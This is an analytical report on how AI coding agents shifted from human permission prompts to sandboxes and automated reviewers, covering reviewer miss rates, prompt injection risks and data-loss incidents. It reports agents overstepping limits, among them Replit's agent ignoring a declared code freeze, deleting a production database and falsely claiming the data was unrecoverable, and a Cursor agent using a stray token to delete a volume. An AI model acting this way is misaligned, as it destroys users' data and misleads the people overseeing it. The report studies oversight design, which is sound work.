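The maker of a coding agent chooses when it asks permission to run a command, and users or their employers can usually change the setting. No law requires the agent to ask. In less than two years, Anthropic went from asking developers about nearly every change to asking about very few, and OpenAI built an optional feature with much the same effect.

### Why early versions asked

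A coding agent works in a loop. The language model proposes a step, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. These steps often run on the developer's computer, with access to her files and passwords, so a bad step can do as much damage as a bad command she typed herself.

In its March 2026 engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, or misjudge how much an action will affect. It may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it wasn't currently seeing this in practice. Excess initiative can look like ordinary problem-solving. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried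 to delete it.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code launched with "the simplest possible defense". The agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers, who can read a command and judge its risk. It didn't expect users of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to understand shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folder the user selects and any services they connect.

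Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch in early 2025, but Anthropic kept manual approval as the default until August 2026. Developers could turn off all the prompts with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". OpenAI's Codex has a similar option with the short name "yolo", which also removes the sandbox. The code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI have used the same name for their auto-approve settings. These options may have reduced the pressure to change the default, since the most annoyed users could already avoid the prompts.

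### From sandboxes to automated reviewers

In 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. Inside it, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but it can't use the network by default. The 84% reduction in prompts mentioned earlier comes from use by Anthropic's own staff, so other developers may have seen a different reduction. Someone also has to configure the sandbox whenever the agent needs access to something new.

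Codex uses a sandbox too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default works freely in the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI recommends this setting only for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. For other folders, it recommends letting Codex read files but requiring approval for changes. With these settings, Codex asks less often where mistakes are easier to undo, much as Felt and colleagues proposed for phones.

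Three companies then reduced permission prompts further in the spring of 2026. In March, Microsoft added permission levels to Visual Studio Code, and Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, its automated reviewer. In April, OpenAI released Auto-review, the equivalent for Codex.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, although some got a one-time offer to switch. Large companies and customers who use Claude through cloud services had more time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. This extended the default to non-developers, who are probably the least able to judge a technical prompt.

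The delay for large companies was short. By December, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default mode for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on recent versions of Claude Code, on all plans.

In May 2026, Codex still sent requests to the user unless someone turned on Auto-review. In August, OpenAI added a command-line option that hands approvals to the reviewer for a single session (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Later that month, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had retired the stricter "untrusted" setting, under which Codex asked before any command that wasn't known to be safe, even inside the sandbox. A developer who wants to approve such commands now has to write a rule for each kind, such as one that requires a prompt before every "git push". If Vaughan is right, OpenAI has made it harder for people who want frequent approval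 prompts to get them.

Not every agent moved in this direction. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a web browser on a remote computer, offered almost no control over permissions, and the researchers found no way to set any for the browser.

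| Product | What triggered a review by default | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at launch | Changing files, running commands or using the network | User |
| Claude Code, December 2026 | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Automated reviewer |
| Codex, May 2026 | Leaving the project folder or using the network | User |
| ChatGPT chat mode, mid-2026 | Any action covered by a permission | User |

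### What developers did with their settings

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. These rates exclude everyone who had turned the prompts off. In August, the company also reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed.

Some of those sessions may have been safe. Anthropic recommends bypassing prompts only in isolated environments, and a developer who follows that advice doesn't put her main computer at risk. The figure is also based on sessions, so one person who starts ten a day affects it as much as ten people who start one each.

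Anthropic also says that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who turned off every prompt, people who tried bypassing once and went back, and people who permanently allowed a single harmless test command.

The rules in users' settings files are more informative. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without approval, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a general tool such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly the same as allowing every command, because a Python script can delete files or send them over the internet. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote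 a rule gave up most of the protection, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about 24% of all users did.

OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person had a rule that always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or prompts.

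These settings are better evidence of what developers want than complaints are, because developers took the trouble to change them. They seem to conflict with Yan's experiment, in which most people chose to be asked first. But Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts about purchases, messages and similar actions, while a developer may answer hundreds about commands that rarely matter to her.

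### Interrupting instead of approving

Developers who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next stop), compared with about 5% for new users.

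Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the tool may have quit before their 750th session, so the comparison may be partly between different kinds of people. Claude Code also asked for permission by default at the time, so new users approved actions partly because they hadn't yet changed the setting.

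*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions outside Anthropic, found somewhat fewer interruptions. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they used the agent. They interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their instructions, mostly by objecting once it had finished. Many developers therefore look at the result, even when they let the agent write all the code.

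Interruptions are a poor substitute for approval when an action is dangerous, because a command can delete a folder in less than a second. In Anthropic's study, none of the five most common reasons for interrupting Claude was specifically about danger. Developers supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

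Anthropic later wrote in its article on containment that this kind of supervision is fallible because users have to notice when the agent goes off track. Noticing this becomes harder as commands grow more complex and people run several agents at once.

The agent can also stop on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. *SWE-chat* found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

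Anthropic concluded from its study that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The data support the claim that experienced users prefer to supervise in other ways. But the study measured how people used the product and did not compare how much harm occurred with and without approval. Anthropic would also have to comply with any such requirement, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

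### How an automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each proposed action in a fixed order, which Anthropic describes as follows:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without review, along with anything the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review and reverse them later.
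3. A separate model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude learns why and looks for a safer way to continue.

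The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules, covering things such as mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending private data elsewhere. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and removed the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might hide instructions there. But without this information, the classifier can't check everything. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

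OpenAI's reviewer covers fewer actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps the same sandbox and limits, and a second agent answers requests to go beyond them. The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions and refuses critical ones. For high-risk actions, it checks for enough evidence that the user authorised them. If the review itself fails, Codex doesn't run the action.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. OpenAI calls the example illustrative, and the proportions would differ with other work and settings.

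In that example, the sandbox eliminates most of the prompts. Asking about every action would produce 10,000 prompts. The sandbox lets 9,280 actions run without one, which leaves 720, and the reviewer reduces that to three. The sandbox limits the damage the 9,280 actions can do, but the reviewer has to judge the other 720 correctly.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

In March and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published how often their reviewers block harmless actions and miss dangerous ones:

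| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by staff | 0.4% | |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of excess initiative | | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% | |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of excess initiative | | 9.7% |

The table can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 0.4% applies to actions of all kinds, while OpenAI's 0.9% applies only to requests that had reached the edge of the sandbox and been approved by users. OpenAI's 9.7% comes from artificial cases, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed far fewer artificial leaks than real cases of excess initiative, though that gap may also be due to the different kinds of danger involved.

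Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

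In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every solution it found outweighed the benefits. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reports a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits.

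Anthropic's design also traded some safety for fewer interruptions. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones in the 52 real cases. Adding the second stage cuts the harmless blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Adding it may well be the right choice, since a reviewer that blocks one harmless action in twelve could drive people back to bypassing it. But a company that follows satisfaction metrics can still weaken oversight after replacing the prompts, by making the reviewer more lenient, and users would be less likely to notice this than the removal of a prompt.

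Even a low rate of wrong blocks adds up over a session:

chance of at least one wrong block = 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of harmless actions in the session. With 26 such actions, the chance is about 10%. Anthropic cites the fact that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work", but wrong blocks alone could produce that number. One Gusto engineer did find the blocks he saw reasonable. To tell the difference, Gusto would have to check what the classifier had blocked.

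### Which metrics drove the change

Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasise interruptions, which count as a satisfaction metric in the broad sense used here. Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor OpenAI's post on Auto-review justifies the change with a survey score. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. OpenAI also tracks how often users override the reviewer and how much delay it adds.

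Annoyance seems to have given both companies a reason to replace the prompts, while safety concerns seem to have limited what they were willing to adopt. If either company had wanted only to minimise interruptions, it could have made its existing bypass option the default, which would have been simpler than building a reviewer. Anthropic kept its prompts for more than a year after it noticed the fatigue and replaced them once it had an alternative it considered at least as safe.

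Output mattered as well. Anthropic reports 25% more pull requests from users of auto mode, but those users chose the mode themselves, so heavier use may explain the increase. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure code quality.

The customers in Vorwerck's article describe work that frequent prompts would make impractical. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. He usually runs three or four sessions at once. In such cases, a person still reviews the code before it goes into use, which catches mistakes but comes too late if the agent has already published a password.

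Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to want longer sessions. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours, and a company that sells access to a model can earn more when people use it more. That incentive would exist even if users didn't mind the prompts. When Anthropic announced the new default, it also stopped charging most Claude Code users for the classifier's extra computation, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

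The safety evidence changed between March and August. In March, Anthropic meant auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and called it "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. By August, it had compared the classifier with ordinary people clicking through prompts, in the experiment described earlier, and had examined harm in real sessions. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for everyone. That is consistent with its March position if careful reviewers are rare, but those reviewers now have to know that manual mode exists and switch back to it.

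### Whether prompts pushed users into riskier settings

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts can make people less safe. Frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, or write rules so broad that they have much the same effect. Others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand. On this view, comparing an automated reviewer with perfect human approval is misleading, because many users had already given up on approving commands.

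The settings data support the first part of this argument. Gusto also says that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. But we can't tell how many people bypassed the prompts because of fatigue. Some may have wanted to leave an agent running overnight, which even a few prompts would have prevented.

A new default also doesn't automatically reach the people who had bypassed the prompts, because Anthropic left existing choices in place. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions, 25 of them in sessions with prompts bypassed and 75 in sessions with prompts. Suppose also that people catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions they are asked about, as Anthropic's testers did, and that the classifier catches 83%, as it did in the 52 real cases:

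| Who uses the automated reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Only people who had prompts before | 62 |
| Everyone | 83 |

Most of the 73 additional actions stopped come from replacing weak human review, and only 21 come from people who had bypassed the prompts. If developers working on their own projects caught 57%, the rough estimate given earlier, they would stop 43 dangerous actions before the change. People who had bypassed the prompts would then account for about half of the gain. So the argument about riskier settings matters more if human review is better than Anthropic's experiment suggests.

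The new default helps people who had written very broad rules and hadn't chosen a different default. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so the classifier now checks commands that nobody checked before. These users get stricter checks than under their old settings, even though they see fewer prompts.

### What critics accept and what they doubt

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic reported that, in a test it commissioned, no attack succeeded against its current models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

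Willison gives an example that he thinks no version of auto mode could handle. A software package tells the agent to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The instruction looks routine, but the tool is malicious and steals all the data it can reach. A person reading the prompt would probably approve it too, so the example doesn't support bringing the prompts back. Willison instead wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

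Anthropic partly agrees with him. It accepts that any model-based reviewer will sometimes miss things, and that a classifier that relies on the user's instructions can't help much when an attacker has tricked the user into giving them. In that case, only a technical limit, such as a sandbox that blocks the network connection, reliably prevents the theft. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions.

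Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can do little to inspect or direct. Claude Code and Codex do let users add their own rules, and OpenAI has published its reviewer's code and default policy, so this criticism applies less to experts than to ordinary users. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers, and none fully achieved all three properties they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

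The change has also altered what the developers of these tools consider normal. In a conversation Willison published, a member of the Claude Code team said of the old prompts, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

### What employers can forbid

Employers have more to lose from a damaging command than individual developers do, and OpenAI lets them require some checks. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex internally, with requirements that administrators set and users can't override. Its staff can let Codex read files or work inside the sandbox, but they can't give it full access. Codex also needs approval before it connects to an unfamiliar website.

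Claude Code's administrators can choose the default mode for everyone or disable auto mode. They can also block particular actions, even for developers who have bypassed the prompts. An organisation can require approval for particular tools that connect Claude to other services. A few prompts appear by default in every mode, such as the one before a command that would delete critical folders, although users who bypass permissions can turn that one off.

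When auto mode appeared in March, an administrator had to approve it before anyone on a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Since August, teams have had it by default unless an administrator chose something else, so a team whose administrator does nothing now gets automated review instead of keeping the prompts.

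Employers can keep permission prompts, but they don't always do so. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but for security and legal reasons the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer began building a system that used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

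These customers still approve some actions themselves. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to speak to other people for him. A Gusto engineer checks every command himself when he works on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. Their choices do match what Yan's participants wanted when an assistant was about to send a message or delete something.

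## What happened when agents acted without effective approval

If permission prompts prevent much harm, agents that ask less often should cause more of it. Anthropic has published one direct comparison. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, including only those from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data.

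The model rated actions from 0 to 10 on two scales: how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. The second scale let Anthropic set aside damage that users had requested.

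Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action with a severity score of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

However, Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its system flagged in each mode. Leaving aside any harm that the system missed,

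share of all sessions with serious harm = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

Suppose the system flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The comparison also depends on what triggers a flag. If a blocked action is enough, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which the reviewer had already prevented the harm.

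Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves would have used manual approval for the work most likely to score a 7. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under a saved approval, without anyone seeing a prompt.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. Chance could easily explain the gap if each group had 100 sessions, but could hardly explain it if each had 1,000.

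The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, and it gives some reason to doubt that replacing prompts with an automated reviewer made Claude Code more dangerous. But it only compares review by a person with review by a model. Anthropic published no such figure for sessions with prompts bypassed, so we can't tell how much harm occurs when neither checks. The other evidence is a handful of incidents in which agents destroyed data.

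### A code freeze that existed only in words

Replit is a service that lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

To prevent unapproved changes, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. According to SaaStr's own account, he repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. But these were only written instructions, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

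The agent also didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. So Lemkin hadn't switched off a prompt or clicked through one. A real prompt might well have prevented the deletion, because he wanted no changes and so had a reason to refuse any request.

Some of these details come from the agent's own explanations, which are poor evidence because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action that isn't the real one. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature, and Lemkin did get the data back. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demo and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work because of the incident.

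### A command the user agreed with

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what happened:

1. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again.
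2. He noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied over his old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it without his noticing, and the old state file, which listed the production system, replaced the current one.
4. The agent announced that it would finish the job with Terraform's "destroy" command, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

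The command deleted the course platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it destroys anything, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. He doesn't say whether Claude Code asked for permission. He knew what the agent was about to run and agreed with it, so a prompt that showed only the command probably wouldn't have saved the data. A list of everything the command would destroy might have saved it, because the list would have included the production database. He had caught the earlier mistake by looking at a similar list.

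The agent had also given him a useful warning that day to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

### A deletion that needed no confirmation

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in the company's test environment through the code editor Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

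Crane complains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Railway asked for no confirmation. Railway gives the same account. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume at once.

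Cursor can ask the user before it runs a command, but Crane doesn't say whether it was set to do so. He may have turned the prompts off or approved the request without reading it. He says written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so, like Lemkin, he was relying on the model to obey.

A confirmation prompt would have given the user only limited help. The request identified the volume by a code, so he couldn't have seen from the text that it contained production data. He might still have refused, since he hadn't asked the agent to delete anything.

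At first PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane.

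### How the companies responded

Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to NDTV, and began separating test databases from production databases that weekend. Replit's current documentation describes this separation. Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to the API within days (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), and Grigorev changed his own setup.

| | Limits on access | Ways to recover | Human approval |
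|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent can't modify the production database | Restore to an earlier version; seven days to recover a removed production database | User approves database changes when publishing the app |
| Railway | Promised to make token permissions clearer | 48 hours to undo an API deletion; delayed deletion of backups | No new step |
| Grigorev | Deletion protection on the database | Separate backups, with a restore test every day | Reviews every plan and runs the commands himself |

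Only Grigorev went back to approving every action. Replit asks for approval only when the user publishes an app. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a copy first. It also introduced a planning mode, in which the agent discusses ideas without changing any code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

The customers wanted more approval steps than they got. SaaStr called for mandatory human approval of destructive actions. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. His proposal has some support, because retyping held people's attention better than the other designs in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments. Typing the volume's name would also have shown him what was being deleted, if the name made that clear.

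Railway had a practical reason to delay deletions rather than require confirmation. Abdelwahab notes that customers' automated scripts rely on the API to carry out their requests. A confirmation step would stop a script running unattended at night, but a delayed deletion wouldn't. Delay also protects people who approve requests without reading them.

Access limits similarly protect data whether or not the user is paying attention. If Replit had separated the databases earlier, the agent couldn't have deleted Lemkin's live data during development. Replit and Railway therefore had good safety reasons to choose these measures, which also interrupt users less. We can't tell from the incidents how much each consideration mattered.

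Narrower credentials would have helped PocketOS too. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. He says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process led customers towards a token with more access than they needed.

These measures do not fully replace approval. A 48-hour undo period works only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it cannot reverse a leak. Anthropic says its automated reviewer, in use among its own staff, blocked an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload had failed.

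Two months after the incident, one of the best-known data losses of 2025, Replit let users run its agent with less supervision. Its September 2025 release notes introduced a choice of autonomy levels, up to a "Max" setting for fully autonomous planning. By then, the company had started to protect production data in another way.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that agents can do serious damage when nobody effectively approves their actions, but not how often this happens or whether prompts would make it rarer. For that, we would need to know how many sessions ran in each mode. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. If those sessions caused 25% of data losses, there would be no sign that bypassing prompts is riskier. If they caused half, the risk per session would be three times as high as in other sessions. Nobody has published their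 share of losses.

Many reports don't make clear what the user approved. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer complained about a lost file. Another user asked why he had approved the deletion, or whether he had set everything to proceed automatically. Railway says its own agent submits all destructive changes for review, but in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* a customer writes that he asked the agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted his database. He doesn't say whether it showed him the change first.

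Publicity also determines which losses people hear about. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Eleven days before his loss, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of API request. In the thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway therefore already knew of the danger, but it changed the API only after Crane's case became widely known. Its chief executive says the improvements were already in development, so publicity may have affected the timing more than the decision.

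Incident databases have the same problems because they draw on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit, for example, reproduces The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Databases can also keep early accounts that overstate the damage. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

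The largest gap in the evidence concerns harm that didn't happen. A developer who reads a prompt, sees that a command would delete the wrong database and refuses it has no incident to report. Automated reviewers leave a record of what they block, and Anthropic has publicised near misses from its own reviewer's records. In one, the reviewer stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand containers and deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of processors. People may have prevented similar damage by refusing commands, but usage data don't show which refusals did so.

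## Where approval steps were kept or added despite the friction

If satisfaction metrics reliably removed approval steps, unpopular ones should rarely last unless something else protects them. The law protects cookie banners, Windows 7 regained one prompt because users asked for it, and employers can make developers keep theirs. Four other approval steps have also survived, and in each case someone different controls the prompt and pays for it:

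| Prompt | Who controls it | Who pays for it | Who benefits | What keeps it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of online payments in the EU | Legislators, with some discretion for banks | Shoppers and shops | Account holders and banks | Law and liability for fraud |
| Apple's request to allow tracking | Apple | Mostly advertisers and app makers | Users who don't want tracking, and perhaps Apple | Apple's own interests |
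| Screen-recording reminders on Macs | Apple | Mac users and app developers | People whose screen an app records without their knowledge | Apple's own judgment |
| Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals | Hospitals and their software suppliers | Doctors | Patients | Concern for safety and fear of lawsuits |

### Online payments

EU law often requires banks to check that the person making an online payment is their customer, which it calls strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) defines this as a check of at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as her fingerprint). For an online payment, the check produces a code that works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who steals it can't use it to pay himself.

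The rule took effect for bank transfers in September 2019 and for cards at the end of 2020. Businesses expected to lose a lot of sales because of it. Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe* based its forecast for the first twelve months on a survey of businesses. Stripe sells payment software that helps shops comply, so it had a reason to publicise a large number.

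Many payments did fail at first. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to PSD2 Questionnaire Interview* (2022) cites a card company's data for early 2021, in which about 22% of card payments in browsers and 53% of those in apps failed at the authentication step. The association represents payment firms and was arguing for looser rules. Some people also try again after a failure, and some of the failed payments were presumably fraudulent, so not every failure was a lost sale. According to MultiSafepay's *How PSD2 & Strong Customer Authentication affect your payment success rates*, an average of about 82% of authenticated payments succeed, and national rates range from 75% to 90%.

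How often banks ask customers to authenticate doesn't fully explain these differences. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* reports that French banks challenge cardholders twice as often as banks elsewhere, yet French customers complete a high share of their purchases. Stripe thinks this is partly because France adopted chip-and-PIN cards early, so people there are used to authenticating. Familiarity may make people less likely to abandon a purchase when prompted, although in the experiments on habituation it also made them less attentive.

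Shops would often leave authentication out if they could choose. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 genuine orders of 50 euros and makes 10 euros on each. If authentication drives away 3% of these customers for good, the shop loses 3,000 euros. If it also halves fraud from 0.2% to 0.1% of sales, it prevents only 500 euros of fraud. Even a shop that bore all the fraud itself would be better off without the prompt. But if every shop dropped it, criminals would have more places to use stolen cards and fraud would probably rise everywhere. The law prevents each shop from dropping authentication and relying on the others to keep it.

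### Whether authentication reduces fraud

According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had twice the fraud rate in 2024 if the bank didn't authenticate them. When the recipient was outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, the overall card fraud rate was about 17 times the domestic rate.

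These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication, because payments abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways and banks choose which payments to check. Authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks authenticating the larger and riskier transfers. The pattern was similar for French cards in 2024, when online payments that banks authenticated had 92 euros of fraud per 100,000 euros, compared with 54 euros for exempt payments that went through the same system (Banque de France, 2025).

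Still, several kinds of evidence suggest that the rule helps. The European Court of Auditors (2025) concluded that the rule had made payments safer. The Banque de France (2026) reported that fraud on online card payments in France fell from 155 euros per 100,000 in 2024 to 124 euros in 2025, though the bank had also introduced other security measures.

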